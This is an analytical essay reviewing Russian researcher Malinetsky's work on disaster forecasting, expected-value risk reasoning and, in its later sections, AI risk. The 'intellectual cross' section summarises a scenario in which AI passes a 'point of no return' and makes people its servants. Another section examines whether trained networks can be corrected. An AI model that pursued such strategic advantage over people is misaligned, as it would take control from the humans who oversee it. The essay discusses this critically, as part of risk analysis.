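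The formula's record in markets is mixed. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) applied it to eleven crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven gave values of m and ω within the ranges the formula's supporters had specified, although the fit could have predicted the large fall during the global downturn at the end of the period. The same paper describes two crash forecasts published in advance, one of which came true.

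One problem is that the fit is unstable. Leaving out a few data points can turn a verdict of "bubble" into "no bubble", according to *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010). The paper attributes this to the formula's "sloppiness", meaning that very different values of the seven numbers fit the data almost equally well. *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) found that estimates of t_c improved only slightly as that date approached, and the improvement was too small to be statistically significant, though the test cases were more extreme than real crashes.

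Even the method's inventors disagreed about how to use it. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that the US S&P 500 index would keep falling into 2004, partly because it resembled Japan's Nikkei index in the 1990s. Johansen, whose analysis of the Nikkei they had used, objected that the similarity was unsubstantiated and that they had dropped restrictions that made the method work. The S&P 500 began a long recovery in the spring of 2003. Johansen still found the evidence for the original method convincing when those restrictions were applied.

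*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) used the kind of test this dispute needs. Its forecasters published a digital fingerprint of their predictions in November 2009, kept the text secret until the predicted dates had passed, and promised to report every case, including the failures. The claim that Malinetsky adopted from others in 2000 was not supported by any such test for earthquakes.

He and his colleagues also drew on a more disciplined method from seismology, the M8 algorithm, which they describe in detail in *The Experimental Stand of the Integrated System of Scientific Monitoring* (Malinetsky, Mitin, Shishov and colleagues, 2009). M8 divides earthquake belts into circles between 384 and 1,333 km across, depending on the magnitude being forecast. In each circle it tracks seven indicators based on smaller earthquakes. Six come from calculating three measures in two ways each: the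 number of earthquakes, the departure of that number from its long-term trend, and how concentrated the earthquakes are. The seventh is the largest count of aftershocks. When at least six indicators, including the aftershock count, are abnormally high in two successive periods, M8 declares an alarm for five years. A second algorithm then narrows the area by a factor of 5 to 20. The seismologists tune the thresholds on past earthquakes but may not change them once the real test begins.

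An alarm that covers hundreds of kilometres and lasts five years might justify inspecting dams and hospitals, but it does not justify evacuating anyone. Malinetsky, Mitin and colleagues also say that similar systems can effectively forecast American recessions, jumps in unemployment in Western Europe and surges of serious crime in Russian regions. They give no count of hits, misses and false alarms for any of these.

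### Adding up the scenarios

Suppose that a forecast exists, with a probability for each outcome. Malinetsky's rule for acting on it is to list all N scenarios, multiply the gain or loss x of each by its probability p, and add up:

S = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N·x_N.

This is the expected value. Malinetsky calls it expected utility, a term economists use for a later refinement. In his view, leaders work with a "subjective" sum that has the same form but uses their own impressions of p and x and covers fewer scenarios. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina say that leaders usually discard the strangest and most inconvenient possibilities, and that people tend to neglect anything with a probability below one in ten thousand.

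Take an imaginary chemical plant with these risks:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss (million roubles) | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Serious accident | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Disaster | 1 in 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 |

The expected loss is 8 million roubles a year, but a manager who ignores the last row counts only 3 million. A safety system that costs 4 million a year and rules out the disaster is worth buying if the full sum is used. It reduces the expected loss by 5 million a year, though the manager would see no saving because he has left the disaster out.

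This lesson is useful whatever the exact probability below which people ignore a risk. Malinetsky has put that cut-off at one in a million (2001), one in a hundred thousand (2009) and one in ten thousand (2025). People also buy lottery tickets at far longer odds than any of these, so they don't always ignore small probabilities. A weakness of the example is that its result depends on the assumed chance of disaster. If the true chance were 1 in 200,000, the safety system would save only half a million roubles a year and wouldn't be worth buying, and no plant has a long enough record to distinguish that chance from the one assumed.

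Heavy-tailed losses cause a deeper difficulty, which Malinetsky and Kurdyumov illustrate with the old St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and wins 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. If it takes k tosses, which has probability (1/2)^k, the player wins 2^k ducats. Each possible result therefore adds (1/2)^k × 2^k = 1 ducat to the expected value, so the sum is infinite, yet people would not pay more than about 20 ducats to play. The chance of winning at least x ducats is 2/x, which is a power law with exponent a = 1.

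Bernoulli's solution was to replace money with its utility, since 100 roubles mean less to someone who already has 1,000. This works for winnings because it reduces the weight of huge prizes. But by the same reasoning, each further rouble lost hurts more than the one before, so the largest disasters weigh even more heavily in the sum.

Malinetsky, Mitin and colleagues concede that the average is no guide to possible catastrophes when the exponent is below 1. They plot deaths in 2,047 technological disasters, with an exponent of 1.3, and injuries in 1,084 natural disasters, with an exponent of 0.57.

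Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this difference. Real losses do have a ceiling, if only the size of the population. If the smallest loss counts as 1 and no loss can exceed L, the expected loss per event is

1 + (L^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a),

or 1 + ln L when a is exactly 1. For a = 1.3, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million moves the expected loss from 3.9 to 4.3, so a poor guess at the worst case does little harm. With a = 0.57 it goes from 44 to about 880. The "objective" sum has then become mostly a guess about the worst event that could ever happen, and this is the kind of risk for which Malinetsky most wants leaders to use it. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina, writing in 2025, promise that a switch from the subjective sum to the objective one would bring an enormous benefit. They turn to power laws directly afterwards, but don't repeat the warning from 2009.

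At the presidium, V. I. Subbotin proposed a different rule. He argued that a man-made system may have accidents but not disasters, and that if its designers cannot ensure this, the field should be closed. In the terms used above, he wanted to limit L but not the average. Malinetsky replied that designers of offshore drilling platforms had expected one breakdown in 20 million years, yet 15 platforms had suffered serious accidents. Since nobody can rule out disaster, he said, designers should keep the worst scenario in mind, but society should still compare the financial costs and benefits and build where the risk is worth taking. That is reasonable for a platform, because the damage one platform can do is limited. Where losses are far more open-ended, the financial comparison fails and Subbotin's rule is probably better, although it could forbid a great deal.

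The losses are hard to price. Malinetsky, Mitin and colleagues complain that official methods count only direct damage, although accidents such as Chernobyl and *Challenger* also held back whole industries for years. They also note that Russia had no agreed value for a human life. The 2025 essay gives $400,000 as the American figure and rejects any project that costs more per life saved. A $100 million project that saves 100 lives costs $1 million per life, so it would fail that test but pass at the $6 million per death that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents.

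### Warnings, operators and the monitoring system

Vorobyov and colleagues suggest that if someone had correctly predicted the 1929 crash in 1926, the prediction might well have had no effect. They call this the Cassandra effect, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. Witnesses of great disasters almost always recall that many people ignored the warnings. A theory of risk therefore has to include the people who receive the forecast. They found that nobody in Russia had even surveyed which people, in which regions, knew what the emergencies ministry could do.

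Their longer-term remedy is a safety culture. Religions took centuries to work out rules for conduct in times of trouble, but nuclear power stations and hundreds of thousands of new chemicals arrived within a few generations. They say the technological age would ideally have its own ten commandments, though they don't draft any.

They are more specific about operators, and argue that no automatic safety system is reliable enough to run without human supervision, because complex plants sooner or later produce situations that nobody foresaw. They want better control panels, and equipment that monitors operators' emotional state and predicts when they are about to break down. They also report an opinion among risk psychologists that no more than 0.5% of managers can act adequately in an emergency, but don't explain where the number comes from.

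At the presidium Malinetsky tied this to the Russia of the 1990s. He argued that technologies a country can run safely at a given level of skill and pay become dangerous when skill and pay fall. Subbotin put more of the blame on design. He said the control system at Chernobyl should have refused commands that made no sense, and that the phrase "hypothetical accident" often hides a faulty design. The two explanations are compatible, but the first favors spending on people and the second favors spending on machines.

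Malinetsky and his colleagues want to connect forecasts with action in a closed cycle. Specialists monitor a hazard, model it, forecast when it will become unstable and work out what to do. The authorities then act, and the specialists assess the result and improve the monitoring. According to the 2025 essay, Russia has not closed this cycle for any type of emergency.

The Academy's institutes tried to build such a system in 2002, with a plan for national scientific monitoring of natural and technological hazards and social instability. The Academy's presidium and the ministry supported the plan, but the government did not approve it. It was rejected for what the essay calls formal reasons, because the project belonged to several departments and no procedure existed for adopting such projects. Russia could have avoided very many disasters if the plan had gone ahead, according to the essay,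 which names none of them. Malinetsky himself told the presidium that data were the weak point of the whole approach, so a monitoring centre might have spent its first years just collecting data.

Malinetsky, Mitin and colleagues describe a smaller version that followed, an "experimental stand" meant to bring together the Academy's data, models and experts to support the ministry's national crisis centre. Their description is mostly about organisation, and they say that the economic models for tracing the effects of an accident were at an early stage. Their most concrete proposal, also the least dependent on grand theory, was for thermal power stations, which were running worn generators long past their intended life. They suggested measuring the rotation of the turbine shafts very precisely and shutting a machine down automatically before it failed, and they report successful trials on one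 class of turbine.

Malinetsky and his co-authors justify forecasting and prevention on economic grounds. They say every rouble spent on them saves 10 to 100 roubles of relief and repair. The 2009 paper attributes this figure to "world experience" and the 2025 essay attributes it to "statistics", but neither cites a study. For major Russian disasters, the essay puts the saving at more than 1,000 roubles for every rouble spent.

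Individual measures may well pay off at such rates, as a cheap valve does when it prevents an explosion that would otherwise have happened. But most safety spending guards against events that would not have happened that year anyway, so a fair ratio has to multiply the avoided loss by its probability and include the cost of false alarms. In the chemical plant above, the safety system returns 1.25 roubles for each rouble spent. To return ten, it would have to cost an eighth as much.

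## Artificial intelligence as a risk to be managed

Malinetsky and Vladimir Ivanov, an economist who sits on the Academy's presidium, applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence* (Ivanov and Malinetsky, 2026). They leave aside military uses and economic prospects. They conclude that AI should be an assistant with a clearly defined range of tasks, neither the "master" of the technological world nor its "joker", Malinetsky's word for a place where a system can jump abruptly into another state.

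### The argument for limits

The argument starts from the idea that new technologies replace one risk with another. Nuclear physics led to power stations and medical scanners, but also to enough weapons to destroy civilisation several times over. Fritz Haber's synthesis of ammonia made both fertiliser and explosives possible, and he later directed gas attacks in the First World War. Ivanov and Malinetsky expect AI to bring dangers on a similar scale because billions of people are beginning to use it.

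They then introduce the expected-value rule, which they trace to fifteenth-century marine insurance, when trading houses shared the cost of failed voyages. A risk manager can improve the expected value by removing the worst scenarios, making bad ones less likely, or changing the gains and losses. The authors suspect that leaders' habit of discarding the worst scenarios explains why Russia's 2008 programme of "four I's" (institutions, investment, infrastructure and innovation) produced no results.

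But they state the formula without assigning a probability or loss to any AI scenario, so they do not use it to reach their conclusion. Someone who expects large gains and little harm could use the same formula to argue for fewer limits.

The gains and losses from using AI for everyday tasks are easy to imagine in numbers. Suppose a system handles 100,000 benefit claims a year and saves 100 roubles on each, or 10 million in all. If it wrongly rejects one claim in 1,000 and each mistake costs 50,000 roubles, the losses are 5 million and the system is worth having. If it wrongly rejects one in 400, the losses rise to 12.5 million, more than the system saves. Nobody can do this calculation for the collapse of a country's culture and education, the danger that worries the authors most.

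Their conclusion may still be sensible. In Malinetsky's own terms, an assistant with a few known tasks stays in a predictable channel, and people can test it on the situations it will meet. The authors don't list the tasks. They come closest when they quote a recommendation, which they credit to an AI index, for medium-sized models in industry, medicine, finance and government. Under the same recommendation, Russia would also build the general-purpose models from which developers would make the medium-sized ones, and a general-purpose model has no defined range of tasks.

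### The "intellectual cross"

A graph that Ivanov calls the "intellectual cross" shows their most dramatic scenario. It plots IQ against time, with AI starting below human beings, catching up and passing them. At first people teach the machine, then each side learns from the other. After a "point of no return", AI has a strategic advantage and people become its servants or slaves, if it needs them at all. The authors don't think AI would seize power by itself, since they expect some people to side with the winner, as some always have.

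The lines are not based on data, and the figures in the text contradict them. Human IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so only about 2% of people score above 132. Ivanov and Malinetsky put Nobel laureates at 140–150 and some AI systems at 150–160. By this measure the lines have already crossed, yet Ivanov and Malinetsky propose limits as though this had not yet happened.

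They partly concede the problem. They describe IQ as a measure of how fast someone solves fairly simple problems, and add that life is not a contest in IQ. If so, we can't tell from the crossing when people lose control. A plot of which decisions people have handed to machines, and whether they could take them back, would be more useful. It would also fit the authors' view that AI can become a master only if people allow it.

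They also call the crossing a bifurcation, but two lines can cross without any loss of stability, as when a child grows taller than a parent.

### Five social dangers

Ivanov and Malinetsky set out the social consequences of AI as six "paradoxes". Five are bad scenarios of a fairly familiar kind.

In the "paradox of late Rome", AI makes the economy so productive that hundreds of millions of people have nothing to do. The authors say that only 1–2% of people are able and willing to do creative work, and recall the idle Romans who demanded bread and circuses. They cite the AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee as predicting that machines will replace half of American workers within 10 to 15 years. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) reported this forecast more cautiously in *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem*, writing that AI would be *technically able* to replace 40–50% of American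 workers. Employers may keep workers they could replace, because of cost, law or what customers want. The forecast period is also still 10 to 15 years, although six years have passed since 2020.

The "paradox of optimisation" is about loneliness. The authors describe couples who sit with their arms around each other while each looks at a phone, and they expect careless use of AI to break more social ties. They say Russia has eight divorces for every ten marriages, but their own totals for 2024 (644,500 divorces and 880,000 marriages) give about seven. Neither figure shows that phones or AI cause divorce.

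The case is stronger for forgery, the "paradox of authenticity". Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture*, describe a video call in which the victim sees their boss, hears things that only the two of them knew, and is then asked for a small favour. Acquaintances of one author lost a flat to this kind of fraud. The 2026 article's estimate of $10.5 trillion a year covers all cybercrime and doesn't show how much AI adds.

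The next risk is the "removal of the teacher". A teachers' union says that Russian schools have about 680,000 teachers and are short of 250,000. Ivanov and Malinetsky fear that officials will fill the gap with screens, and that pupils will let AI do their work because copying is easier than understanding. Demand for cheating was already high, with Russians spending 158 million roubles on hidden earpieces during the 2025 exam season. Ivanov and Malinetsky's remark that AI doesn't yet program very well is out of date, since it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This makes their worry about education more serious.

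The fifth danger is "hypercontrol", a term from the French writer Jacques Attali. The authors' example is Chinese social rating, under which people on a blacklist may be unable to book flights, get loans or send their children to private schools. China has no single score for every citizen, but the blacklists exist, and AI makes it cheaper to track people.

The 2025 culture article goes much further. It treats a list of changes that Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, expected by 2025 as a Western plan for an "electronic prison". One item is a trillion sensors connected to the internet. But Schwab's expecting these changes doesn't make them a plan, and many sensors collect no personal data, such as those that measure the temperature of a pipe.

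### Can anyone correct a trained network?

The sixth paradox concerns "trusted AI", systems meant to be reliable, safe, transparent, fair and ethical, among other things. Ivanov and Malinetsky doubt that anyone can build them.

They compare AI with ordinary software. Windows XP had 45 million lines of code with about 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines, or about 22,500 errors. They argue that programmers could in principle find and fix every one with enormous effort. But developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules, and nobody knows in advance what its weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) will be. They say that if we dislike the result, we can't correct it, so we have to treat AI as another biological species.

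This overstates the difference, as a look at training shows. The developer's software gives the network an example, measures the error E in its answer, and works out how E would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

w → w − η · ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this a vast number of times. If the finished network behaves badly, developers can collect examples of the bad behaviour and train it further in the same way. The recommendation on medium-sized models, which the authors quote with approval a few lines later, relies partly on this kind of further training.

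Developers can't trace a fault in a neural network to one line of code. Correcting it changes many weights at once and may alter behaviour that had been fine. They can test the corrected network on only a sample of situations, so a fault may remain in the others. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Microsoft was still finding faults in Windows XP after more than a decade of patches.

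Language models can be corrected, at least for known faults. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on answers written by people and on people's rankings of its own answers. The corrected models still made up facts, but less often, and people preferred the answers of a small corrected model to those of an original more than 100 times its size. These results are hard to reconcile with the phrase "cannot be corrected". But a method that reduces measurable failures may not help with failures nobody has noticed.

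Another approach, called interpretability, is to look inside the network. Researchers have found patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. However, nobody has a complete account of how a large model works. So Ivanov and Malinetsky are right that nobody can yet inspect a network and certify that it is safe, although their claim that nobody can correct one is wrong.

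Comparing AI to a species is useful up to a point. People work with dogs without understanding their neurons, by training them, watching how they behave and keeping some of them on a lead. But developers can also copy a network, restore last month's version of it, or put it through the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a dog.

Akhromeeva and colleagues had described the problem better in 2020, as one of transparency. An AI system recommends a decision that the manager doesn't understand. The decision might save the situation, or it might lead to disaster because the training examples included no similar situations. They predicted that testing AI systems would become a common profession, which is a more practical response than treating AI as a species.

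### What Newton's method shows

Ivanov and Malinetsky also offer a mathematical argument. They say that a neural network recognises something by deciding which catalogue entry is closest to it, and that Newton's method can be applied to such problems. Their example is the equation z³ − 1 = 0, which has three solutions, or roots, in the complex numbers: 1, −½ + (√3/2)i and −½ − (√3/2)i, where i is the square root of −1. Plotted on a plane, the roots form the corners of an equilateral triangle.

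Newton's method starts from a guess and improves it again and again by the rule

z_new = z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²) = (2z³ + 1)/(3z²).

Starting from 2, the guesses run 1.42, 1.11, 1.01, 1.00 and settle on the root 1. Starting from 2.01 gives the same root. Elsewhere the method is far more sensitive. These three starting points are less than 0.02 apart:

| Starting guess | Root reached |
|---|---|
| −0.784 | 1 |
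| −0.789 + 0.009i | −½ − (√3/2)i |
| −0.789 − 0.009i | −½ + (√3/2)i |

From each starting guess, the next guess lands close to zero. The rule then divides by the square of that tiny number, which throws the guess some 800 units away, in a direction that depends on the small difference between the starting guesses. The first starting guess ends at the root furthest from it. The regions that lead to each root have a fractal border, which is equally intricate at every magnification. The authors conclude that a slight change in the data can likewise make AI give a wrong answer.

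The conclusion is true, but this is not the reason. A typical image classifier produces an answer by passing the image through a fixed series of layers, not by searching for a root from a starting guess. Training does proceed by repeated steps, but it normally uses the simpler rule given earlier and ends before the network receives a new picture. The analogy better fits Hopfield networks, an older type that updates repeatedly until it settles on a stored pattern.

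Better evidence comes from experiments on neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), altered images so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the networks misclassified them. Any system that sorts things into categories has borders where a small change matters. Judging safety requires knowing how many real cases lie close to a border, and the equation doesn't show this. In Newton's example, the border has no area, and any guess near a root is safe.

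The example also weakens the authors' contrast between programs and networks. Newton's method is one line of ordinary, correct code, and anyone can follow every step, but its result is still very hard to predict near the border. Finding and fixing every programming error would therefore not make a system predictable.

### The "third nature"

Malinetsky had been working towards these limits for several years. The 2025 culture article cites Malinetsky, Kulba, Makhov and colleagues (2019), *Strategic Risks in the Context of System Analysis*, for the claim that AI creates fundamentally new risks in complex systems. Much of that paper is about rivalry between civilisations, but it borrows one useful argument from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. Lem argued that chance matters again as weapons make decisions faster and faster, because very fast systems also make mistakes very fast.

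This resembles Perrow's point about failures that spread before operators can step in. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by almost a tenth and most of the way back within about half an hour. This happened without advanced AI, so the risk comes from speed and from removing people from the decision.

Akhromeeva and colleagues warned in 2020 against leaving such "last questions" to machines. They argued that people are tempted to do so because it frees them from responsibility. In their view, culture should therefore decide what to give to AI and what to keep, as political leaders once found the wisdom to ban chemical and biological weapons.

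They give the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a question that calculation can't settle. Two suspects get three years each if both deny a crime, and one year each if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets five years and the other goes free. But calculation does settle what each should do, because denying brings a shorter sentence whatever the other does. Both then serve three years when they could have served one, and avoiding that requires trust or an enforceable agreement rather than better arithmetic.

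By 2025 the argument had shifted to self-organisation. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina call the biosphere the first nature, the technosphere the second, and the new space of information networks the third. Language, religion, printing and the internet all help large numbers of strangers to act together. They support this with Sergei Kapitsa's equation for the human population N, which is related to the blow-up equation du/dt = u². With ample resources, the populations of most species grow at a rate proportional to their size, but in Kapitsa's equation the human population grows at a rate proportional to N². They attribute this to people's ability to pass on life-saving techniques.

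With the constants they give, the equation predicts that a world of four billion people will grow by about 85 million a year, which is close to the actual figure for the 1970s. For eight billion people it predicts 340 million a year, but the actual figure is now around 70 million. The authors acknowledge that growth has slowed sharply. Even where the equation fits, it doesn't show that cooperation caused the growth, and it contains nothing about computers.

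The authors fear that the third nature will damage the ability that produced it. People can weigh only five to seven factors in a decision, and networks flood them with useless information. AI and constant entertainment might then leave most adults as dependent as children. The authors want schools to concentrate on order parameters, the few things that matter most, and to use AI as a regulated helper. They also say that computers "finished" chess, because spectators now check whether a grandmaster finds the machine's move. But chess has survived, and far more people play it online now than before computers became unbeatable.

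The go-playing program AlphaGo, which beat the world champion Ke Jie in 2017, is their favourite example of a machine that taught itself. Both the 2025 culture article and Ivanov and Malinetsky state that its developers showed it no human games, but this confuses two versions of the program. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Master, the version that played Ke Jie, began its training on human games. Their later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and then beat Master by 89 games to 11. The general point that a machine can teach itself therefore stands, with AlphaGo Zero as the evidence.

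### Limits on AI and a race to build it

Alongside the warnings, Malinetsky calls for Russia to develop AI much faster. The essay in memory of Kulba says that Russia undervalues the field and spends 350 times less on it than China. Ivanov and Malinetsky repeat the figure, but they cite an index for 2020, so the figure may be badly out of date. They also think that if Soviet ministries had not blocked a national computer network called OGAS, the internet would probably have been Soviet and Russia would now be an AI superpower.

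These two demands are compatible if the limits apply to the decisions AI may make and the spending goes toward improving its capabilities. A country could invest heavily in medical AI and still require a doctor to make the diagnosis.

Limiting AI and developing it are harder to reconcile in military matters. Malinetsky expects autonomous machines to take over much of the fighting in future wars. In *Strategic Stability, Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Risks of Military Conflicts*, Malinetsky, Kulba and colleagues (2023) want states to agree now to prevent this new stage of the arms race. But they also argue that Russia must first greatly strengthen its computing. They reason that Soviet and American negotiators could agree to cut nuclear weapons because their arsenals were comparable, and that agreement on computer security probably also depends on comparable capabilities. The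 essay in memory of Kulba likewise treats NATO's plans for AI as a challenge that needs a worthy response.

If every country waits to sign a treaty until it has caught up, the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent takes place first, even though equal strength may well make a treaty easier to sign. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because each side is safer if it builds, whatever the other does, but both are less safe once both have built than if neither had. An AI treaty would also be harder to verify than a nuclear one, because inspectors can count missiles, but anyone who has a trained network can copy it in secret.
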